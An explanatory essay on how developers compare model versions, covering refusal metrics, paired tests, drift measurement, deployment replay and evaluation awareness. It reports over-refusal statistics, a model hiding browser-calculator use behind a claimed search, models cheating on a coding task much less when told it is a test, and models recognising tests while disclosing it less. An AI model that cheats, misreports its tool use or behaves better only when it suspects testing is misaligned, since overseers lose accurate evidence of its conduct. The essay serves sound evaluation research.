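The example assumes that a model either answers or refuses. OpenAI moved away from that binary approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training the model to help as much as the rules allow. This training focuses on what the reply contains, whereas earlier training focused on what the user seemed to intend.

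Two prompts illustrate the problem. Both asked o3, an older reasoning model, for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the first prompt, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, blunter one in a single sentence. Given the first prompt, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. If OpenAI had stored o3's replies as correct, it would have kept an answer to the first prompt that was too dangerous and a refusal of the second that was needlessly unhelpful.

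Supervised fine-tuning taught GPT-5 three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply received two scores between 0 and 1, and

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

The helpfulness score also gives credit for useful alternatives and well-explained refusals. Suppose a full answer would be a severe violation, so its safety score and reward are both 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, which gives it a reward of 0.1. General guidance that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.7. A test that gave full marks only to refusals would rank the bare refusal above the general guidance.

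Multiplying the scores lets a higher score on one partly make up for a lower score on the other. A reply with scores of 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would score higher than the general guidance, even though it breaks the rules slightly.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may now give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use. Because a refusal that was right under the old policy can be wrong under the new one, any stored label needs a note of which version of the rules it follows.

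Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair were meant to differ only in their safety training. The other two, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many ways. Each model wrote four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and an AI grader scored the replies.

In the controlled pair, the new training made replies safer on prompts with unclear intent and left safety about the same on other prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the new training also raised the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and general safety advice the next lowest.

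The human evaluation is more independent because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy. It used replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, and three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies.

| Measure | Controlled: trained to refuse | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Reply chosen as more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

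The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the new training slightly increased failures on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Counting failures would show only this regression, but OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably less severe.

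A developer can also improve refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes one such method, which adds explanations and constructive alternatives. A test that records only whether the model refused would miss that improvement, and one that compares the wording with old refusals would count it as a fault.

### What refusal rates leave out of system cards

Anthropic's system cards report a new model's refusal rates next to those of earlier models, on prompts that Anthropic has already sorted into harmful and benign. A new model that stops refusing benign prompts therefore scores better, no matter how often its predecessor refused them.

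Two models can refuse at similar rates and still differ in important ways. Without a system prompt, Opus 4.8 refused 0.36% of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 0.31%, a difference within the margin of error. But Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Opus 4.8's refusals were longer and more elaborate. It would acknowledge the request, explain its reasoning at length and then redirect the user, which sometimes prolonged the exchange or disclosed more than necessary. In response, Anthropic strengthened the conciseness instruction in the system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer app.

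Comparing Opus 4.8 with its predecessor exposed a fault that the refusal rate could not show. But requiring Opus 4.8 to match the length of the old refusals would have been a mistake. Its refusals also offered constructive alternatives more often, which the reviewers counted as a strength.

By mid-2026, over-refusal had almost disappeared from these tests. Anthropic's September card gives the following results for models without a system prompt:

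| Model | Benign prompts refused | Harmful requests with a harmless reply | Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | 97.09% | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 96.34% | 69% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 94.67% | 60% |

Mythos 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts, but it gave harmful replies more often than the other two models. Most of the gap between it and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to make injecting safer. A program that looks for refusals might have given that reply a perfect score. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the replies it flagged discouraged drug use, so some may be defensible as harm reduction.

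The system prompt on claude.ai raised the share of harmless replies to 99.53%, but with it the model refused 0.34% of benign prompts. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the prevented failures were.

Low over-refusal also coincided with slightly worse handling of self-harm. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that neither model refused any benign prompts about self-harm when run without a system prompt. Yet its experts judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line. Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a clinically contested practice, and was more likely than Mythos Preview to introduce diagnoses that users had not mentioned. A refusal rate does not measure these faults because they occur in the answers the model gives.

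The numbers for longer conversations are weaker evidence of a decline. In the June card, Mythos Preview responded appropriately 70% of the time and Mythos 5 54% of the time, but in the May card Mythos Preview's rate was also 54%. Anthropic attributes such differences between cards to routine updates of its tests, and each of these rates has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The experts' reading of the conversations is better evidence that Mythos 5 was worse than Mythos Preview. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5 reached 96%.

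By September, Mythos 5.1 was less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, but it tended to describe self-harm as something that can bring relief. These replies discouraged self-harm and directed users to human support, but Anthropic still considered the description undesirable and changed the system prompt, which partly corrected the problem.

The September rates also exclude requests blocked by the separate classifiers that screen requests to Fable. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable Opus model answers instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. A model can therefore have a refusal rate near zero in its system card and still be unavailable for whole subjects.

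Vals AI published one set of scores that included the Opus answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The stricter scores fairly measure what Fable itself will do for a customer. They are flawed as a measure of safety because they penalize the blocks Anthropic intended along with the mistaken ones, while a test that rewards every refusal credits both.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Many everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, no longer triggered a switch.

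### Tests that pair safe and unsafe requests

A better test includes safe and unsafe requests that resemble each other, and scores the model on both. XSTest, released in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe counterparts. OR-Bench, released in 2024, has about 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are acceptable, and a much smaller set of harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

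Anthropic's recent tests match prompts by subject instead of one by one. Its test of Claude Code, a coding tool, has 61 malicious prompts and 61 that are benign or have both good and bad uses but are permitted. It runs each prompt ten times. The June card gives these results for the models without additional safeguards:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
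| Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |

Mythos 5 completed about 52 more of the 610 runs on permitted requests than Mythos Preview did, but it also complied in about 31 more of the 610 malicious runs. If complying with a malicious request is more than about 1.7 times as bad as failing a permitted one, Mythos 5 did worse on this test. Assuming that every failure on a permitted request was a refusal, total refusals fell from about 636 to 553, but someone looking only at that total could not tell that the model had become both more useful and less safe.

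Paired tests are less likely to preserve a predecessor's bad refusals because each label depends on the request and the developer's rules, not on the predecessor's decision. Suppose a predecessor refuses everything that mentions poison. It scores 100% on the unsafe half of a test about poison and 0% on the safe half, for an average of 50%. A model that answers everything also averages 50%. A candidate that handles 90% of each half correctly averages 90%, even though it disagrees with the predecessor on most of the safe prompts.

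The two requests in a pair can be very similar. Fable 5.1's safeguards let users search source code for security flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code. Anthropic tests the two kinds of search separately, so it can see whether the safeguards block fewer searches of source code without also blocking fewer searches of compiled programs.

Pairs of prompts can also test whether a model treats people equally. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs that ask for opposing political viewpoints. Fable 5 refused these prompts more often than other recent models, but it usually did so for both sides. That is balanced but not necessarily right, since a model that refused every political question would also be balanced. Anthropic therefore reports the refusal rate separately. Without a system prompt, the refusal rate fell from 5.1% for Mythos 5 to 2.1% for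 Mythos 5.1, while the score for even-handedness rose from 94.9% to 98.3%.

Paired tests stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. On Anthropic's election test, which has 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts, Opus 4.8 refused one benign prompt and Mythos 5 refused none. Anthropic introduced harder tests with Opus 4.6 because the old ones were nearing this point. It had dropped the harder single-prompt tests by Opus 4.8, when recent models were scoring at or near the maximum on both the harmful and benign versions.

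As with negative flips, the labels must not come from the predecessor. People who know the current rules should sort the requests without seeing the predecessor's replies, and recheck the labels whenever the rules change.

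## How to tell an improvement from a regression

Paired prompts work well when the developer's rules settle whether a model should answer. Other differences between two versions are harder to judge. A reply may have become warmer, longer or more cautious, and the change alone doesn't show whether it got better. A developer can find out in six steps:

1. Write down what must stay the same and what should change.
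2. Measure how often the predecessor disagrees with itself.
3. Find the prompts on which the candidate differs from it by more than that.
4. Sort those differences by kind.
5. Have reviewers who don't know which reply is newer judge them against a written standard.
6. Weigh the results by severity and decide.

The steps come from separate pieces of research, and combining them in this order is a proposal rather than an established practice.

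### Requirements, records and declared changes

A requirement is a rule that every version must follow, such as returning valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, whenever a customer's software requests it. A record describes what one version did, such as the predecessor's reply about the soup bar. Test suites often store both as a prompt with an expected reply, and a developer who treats them alike ends up requiring new versions to repeat old habits.

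*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies building software on someone else's model write "production contracts" with measurable limits, test each type of risk separately, and hold back any update that breaks a limit until someone has reviewed it. For a coding assistant, the contract might set limits that don't refer to the old model: more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all JSON must be valid, and no code may break the security rules.

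A record of the predecessor's reply should include the model version, the date, the rules in force at the time, and whether anyone judged the reply correct. If the candidate's reply doesn't match the recorded one, someone reads both. The record expires when the rules change or a reviewer finds the old reply wrong. If reviewers approve the old reply, the developer can write a requirement stating what was good about it, so that any reply with the same merits passes.

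Before testing, the team should also declare what it intends to change, because if it waits until it has seen the results, it could call any regression intentional. It might write that the candidate will praise no more than 10% of unsound business plans, down from 30%, and that its refusals, formats and replies about sound plans should stay the same. The team can then check whether the correction worked and read most closely the changes it didn't expect.

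Reviewers should still judge declared changes by the same standard as any other, because a declared change can be wrong. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have declared that it wanted users to return to ChatGPT more often, and HH would have met that goal.

### Measuring ordinary variation

A chat model can reply differently each time it gets the same prompt, so some differences between versions are due to chance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. On questions about whether a model would take more access or influence than its task needed, two sets from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

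The computers that run a model also add variation to its scores. The scores of Kaplan's unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so developers should run both versions side by side.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and labels each reply by whether it refuses, what advice it gives, how much it praises and whether its format is valid. The predecessor answers every prompt twice, and the labels on its two replies differ for 400 prompts. The candidate's labels differ from the predecessor's for 1,000. Roughly 400 of those 1,000 differences are probably due to chance, but the totals don't show which ones.

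To find out which differences are real, the developer can run both versions ten more times on each of those 1,000 prompts. If the predecessor praises a plan in nine of its ten replies and the candidate in only one, the difference is real, whereas counts of five and six are probably noise. Suppose 600 real differences remain.

This method misses small shifts across many prompts. If the candidate praises every bad plan 5 percentage points less often, no single prompt will stand out, so the developer should also compare overall rates.

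A report that a test found no change should state the smallest change the test could have detected. Kaplan used 30 questions, each worded in six ways. This could detect a drop of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. For models that gave it less consistently, the smallest detectable drop was about 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models and little from the AI that scored the answers, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better scorer.

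### Reading the differences

The next step is to read the differences without assuming that each one is a fault in the candidate. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems in use, defines a measure of drift that amounts to churn in the action a system takes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Abbas and colleagues write that a nonzero value "is not itself a failure", because the update may have changed outcomes for the better. They use the measure to identify requests that someone should inspect.

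A penalty on drift would count corrections as faults, just as a churn limit does. If the developer inspects the differences instead of penalizing them, a correction takes a reviewer a few minutes to check.

Abbas and colleagues point out that the measure doesn't detect changes within an answer. It counts both praise for the soup bar and honest arithmetic about it as answering. Developers therefore need to sort differences by more than the action taken. Labeling each difference by kind also helps them send it to the right reviewer. For example, an accountant can judge changed business advice, and a program can check most formats.

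Reviewers should see the two models' replies in random order, without model names. They should first decide whether each reply meets the written standard, and only then which is better. If they only pick the better one, they may choose the milder of two flattering replies without recording that both failed.

The 600 differences might come out like this:

| Kind of difference | Candidate better | Candidate worse | Equally good | Total |
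|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone or length | 110 | 70 | 120 | 300 |
| Advice | 120 | 30 | 0 | 150 |
| Answering or refusing | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Format | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 170 | 130 | 600 |

Reviewers preferred the candidate's reply in 300 of the 470 cases where they had a preference, or 64%. The table also shows that the candidate's advice has improved a great deal, but every format change that mattered was for the worse.

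Reviewers should also read a sample of the prompts on which the versions did not differ, to find flaws that both share.

### How many differences to judge

Cormier and colleagues calculated how many wins a new version needs before a developer can rule out luck. A win is a difference on which the new version is better. A version no better than the old one would get that many wins less than 5% of the time.

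| Differences judged | Wins needed | Losses allowed | True share of wins that gives a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 96% |
| 100 | 59 | 41 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 473 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 4,917 | 52% |

Even a large test set can contain few cases where the old and new versions differ. In an example from Cormier and colleagues, a small change to a classifier affects one case in 1,000, so a test set of 10,000 contains only ten differences. With so few differences, the new version has to be better almost every time to pass reliably.

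By the same calculation, the candidate in the example needed about 254 wins out of 470. It won 300, which is very unlikely to be luck.

The calculation assumes that the differences are independent, but ten rewordings of the soup-bar question are closer to one difference than to ten. Reusing a test set is also a problem, because if a developer tries 20 versions that are no better than the old one, about one will pass by chance. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a fixed set of requests, so that results are comparable over time, and on a fresh set, to check whether the results hold for new requests.

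### Rare and severe failures

Cormier and colleagues' thresholds count every win and loss equally, although a single dangerous reply among 473 losses could outweigh all 527 wins.

Such a failure may also be too rare to appear in the test. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate that a failure must occur on average about three times in 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 100,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in a million replies would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in that test.

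Abbas and colleagues deal with severity by dividing harms into two groups. Some have a cost that people can reasonably estimate, such as a mistaken refund or wasted staff time, and a developer can weigh those against the benefits. For severe harms, such as dangerous medical errors, the developer sets a maximum probability that no amount of benefit can offset:

*probability of the harm ≤ its limit*

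The limit should hold for each affected group of users as well as on average. This framework includes no experiments, and it is hard to verify that a model meets its limits. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a million replies, a developer would need to see about three million replies without that failure. For the most serious harms, it makes more sense to search for failures deliberately, with help from experts and with prompts designed to cause them.

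In the example, the developer should not release the candidate yet, despite its 300 wins. The developer should first fix the formats and read the 30 worse decisions about answering or refusing. If those are needless refusals, the developer might accept them for now, but if even one is a detailed answer about making a weapon, the developer has to find the cause. Neither problem is a reason to undo the 120 improvements in advice.

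### Replaying old conversations

The procedure depends on which prompts the developer tests. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, takes them from real use, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team takes conversations that users had with the previous model, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user message. The candidate then writes the next reply. A grader model estimates how often the candidate misbehaves in these replies, and a separate automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the team measures real conversations in the same way to check its forecasts.

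The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the actual rates. It also made retrospective forecasts for earlier releases.

Deployment Simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. For forbidden content, such as sexual material, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which covers only forbidden content and uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). Across all categories with large changes, including deception about the use of tools, Deployment Simulation was right 84% of the time.

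Forecasts of the exact rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published in June, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was no better than that of assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although the simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8 of 11 categories.

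This is less damaging than it sounds, because many rates barely moved between the two models and assuming no change was often nearly right. But a forecast of no change can never be used to predict a new problem. Using the predecessor's rate as a forecast also doesn't imply that the rate is acceptable, unlike the "no worse than the last model" rule.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and they acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. The method did better at discovering the behavior. A retrospective test showed that the audit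 would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

### How the replay depends on older models

Deployment Simulation depends on earlier models partly because an older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. Williams and colleagues checked how much this mattered by having GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2. They concluded that with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

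That result may not apply to sycophancy, which models tend to continue once it appears in a conversation. The 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll list for their companion study include emotional reliance but not sycophancy or over-refusal. A developer could also test the candidate on users' opening messages alone, which would remove the older model's influence but miss flattery that appears only after users push back.

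The forecast also depends on GPT-5 Thinking, the oldest model in the series, which graded the replies. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards. But the same graders measured the real rates after release, so if they fail to detect a kind of misbehavior, it will be missing from both the forecast and the measured rates.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge a related risk in a comparison of 15 models from four companies, where an OpenAI judge might have been "marking its own homework". They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking is therefore unlikely to result from a quirk of one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share a bias toward OpenAI's models.

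Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat was much less reliable for failures linked to tools and long tasks, which those older conversations rarely contain.

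### Changes that appear only in some settings

Two versions of a model can behave alike in one setting and very differently in another. To test whether the measuring method could detect such differences, Kaplan trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice. Some copies learned only from correct advice, and others from a mix that included some subtly harmful advice. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each copy declined resources or influence it didn't need, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

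| Harmful share of the advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A training set that was three-quarters harmful seemed to have no effect when the model could reason before answering, but with reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. Customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a developer that compares two versions only in their default setting could miss a serious regression or overestimate an improvement that disappears when reasoning is off.

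A single score can also hide changes. In a preliminary test of seven traits, Kaplan found that the overall score did not change even though two traits had clearly shifted. The experiments used two small models and deliberately harmful training, so they don't show how often ordinary updates cause such changes.

Kaplan argues that a flawed AI judge can still detect change, because a bias that affects both versions equally cancels out when the developer compares them. Marking every reply half a point too high, for example, doesn't affect the comparison. But a judge that scores flattering replies higher will report a drop in flattery as a change for the worse.

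### Describing differences in words or internal features

The simplest tools for explaining what has changed have a language model read both versions' replies and describe the differences, as in the rubric method of Rezaei and colleagues. These descriptions can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but they are only hypotheses. The developer should check them on fresh prompts, because a model asked to find differences will usually report some.

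Other tools look at a model's internal activity. Kaplan describes two, persona vectors and trait-space monitoring. Both find a pattern of activity that separates replies with a trait, such as sycophancy, from replies without it. They then measure how far training moves the model along that pattern. In Qwen, these readings shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, even when the model's answers with reasoning on had not changed. A developer could therefore treat a shift in the readings as a reason to test further.

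Internal readings also have limits. Only people with access to the model's internals can take them, and the tools Kaplan describes track traits that someone has chosen in advance. A large shift away from sycophancy might be what the developer wanted, or it might mean that the candidate has become needlessly harsh, so someone still has to read the replies to find out which.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

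If a signal inside the models could identify regressions, reviewers could go straight to those cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) looked for such a signal in small open models. The main tests covered five updates and six sets of questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The signals included the new model's confidence and several measures of how much its behavior or internal activity differed from the old model's.

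No single signal worked best on every task. The new model's confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of change between the versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code, though the best signal for those tasks still depended on the update. A large change is therefore not a reliable sign of a regression, which is another reason to inspect differences before penalizing them.

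Regressions were also much harder to predict without knowing whether the old answer had been right. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen regression above another randomly chosen question, so guessing would score 0.5. On one multiple-choice test, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old model had answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all questions. This is probably because low confidence suggests that the new answer is wrong, but not that the old one was right.

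Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they report showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on 164 coding problems, or about three problems. In the other two, the old model fixed some of the new model's errors but replaced too many of its correct answers with wrong ones. The same approach could be worse for advice, because the old model might bring back flattery that the new one had dropped.

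### A warmer tone

Suppose the candidate is warmer than its predecessor and has also begun to praise weak ideas. Reviewers should judge the two changes separately, checking first whether the facts and advice have changed and then whether the praise fits the quality of the idea. If a reply about a user's planned soup bar opens by acknowledging how much the plan means to them but still includes the warning that it will lose money, the warmth has done no harm. If the reply omits the expected loss, the candidate has regressed.

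Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The first change is an improvement and the second is a regression. A single score for tone might show only that the model had become less warm, and the developer might respond by bringing back the excessive praise.

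Some changes in tone are neither better nor worse by any written standard. A user vote is a good way to choose between them, as long as the developer first removes any dishonest replies.

### A changed political answer

Suppose a user asks whether voting should be compulsory. The predecessor argues that it should be, while the candidate gives the main arguments on each side without choosing between them. Which answer is better depends on the developer's policy. If the policy is to stay neutral on disputed political values, the candidate has corrected a fault, even if many users agreed with the old answer.

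Reviewers can check the factual claims in both replies, such as how turnout changed in countries that adopted compulsory voting. They can also use paired prompts, as Anthropic does, to check whether the candidate treats supporters and opponents of compulsory voting alike. The developer should choose reviewers with different political views. Averaging their verdicts would hide any split along political lines.

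The procedure can't always resolve such cases. Kaplan accepted a test question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer, and many political questions could never meet that condition. For those questions, the developer has to choose a policy, publish it and declare the change before testing. The developer should also check the date, because an answer about an election or a law may have changed only because the facts did.

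### A format that customers' software depends on

Suppose an online shop uses the model to check whether a shopper qualifies for a refund, and the shop's software accepts only "yes" or "no". The candidate returns "true" or "false". Reviewers might find the two formats equally clear, but the shop's software would fail on every request. In this case the old behavior is worth keeping for its own sake, and the developer should make the format a requirement or give its customers time to adapt.

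Chishti and colleagues found several changes of this sort in a small manual test of seven Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped some output in extra data, and some models added explanations when the instructions asked for code only. Code for databases and logins changed less, so an overall score could have hidden the problems with JSON.

The comparison used only 25 prompts and ran each one three to five times. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The testers suggest that Anthropic might have changed something behind the scenes, but ordinary variation could also explain the difference. Measuring how often Sonnet 4's results changed when the same prompt was repeated would have helped separate the two explanations.

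A format requirement can also preserve a flaw if it covers more than the format. When one of the prompts had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while three later models returned it empty. If the customer requires every field to contain a value, a model that invents missing values will pass and one that leaves them blank will fail. The requirement should specify the fields' names and types but allow the model to mark a value as unknown.

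### When the standard or the reviewers share the flaw

The procedure depends on the quality of its written standard. If a team bases the standard on the predecessor's most popular replies, the standard can reward flattery, just as a rubric drawn from old replies can. Reviewers who apply it faithfully would then reproduce that flaw, even if they don't know which reply is newer.

Checking the standard against real outcomes can help. For business advice, the developer could test both versions on old plans from businesses known to have survived or failed, with the names removed. One failure proves little, because good plans also fail, but a standard that favors praise for hundreds of plans that soon failed needs correcting. Few kinds of advice have such clear outcomes, so Abbas and colleagues recommend that regulators, independent reviewers or the people at risk have a say in setting the limits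 and costs, and that the developer publish its reasons.

Reviewers may also be used to the flaw. Someone who has talked with the predecessor for a year may recognize its style even when the replies are unlabeled, or may now take constant praise for ordinary politeness. The developer can recruit some reviewers who have used neither version and compare their choices with regular users' choices. If the newcomers prefer the candid reply much more often, familiarity may be affecting the regular users' judgment, although the two groups could also differ in other ways.

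### When one version suspects a test more often

One version of a model may suspect more often than another that it is being tested, as Anthropic's audits of the Mythos models showed. The UK's AI Security Institute discusses this kind of problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

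Suspicion of being tested distorts a comparison when it changes one version's behavior more than the other's. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it always does, and two versions that both behave slightly better under suspicion may still rank correctly.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an example from a coding task that tempts models to cheat. The test compared the usual prompt with one that began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

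| Model | Cheating rate, usual prompt | Cheating rate, told it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the usual prompt, the newer version cheated 23 percentage points less often. When the prompt mentioned the benchmark, the gap doubled to 46 points. A developer that used only the second prompt would greatly overestimate the improvement. Even the 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, if it sometimes recognized the test without being told. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

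Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough to correct for this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but the newer model disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer that relied on what the models wrote would conclude that awareness had fallen sharply, even though the newer model was better at recognizing tests.

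A better approach is to repeat peralice's comparison on many tasks, running both versions with and without a statement that they are being tested. If the statement changes one version's behavior much more than the other's, the developer should not trust the comparison between them. Kaplan also suggests checking whether the questions that look most like tests give different results from the rest. In Kaplan's experiments they did not.

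Real conversations also give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from traditional evaluations. That makes replay one of the most promising ways to compare versions fairly. But a newer model may notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed, so developers need to repeat the measurement with each candidate.
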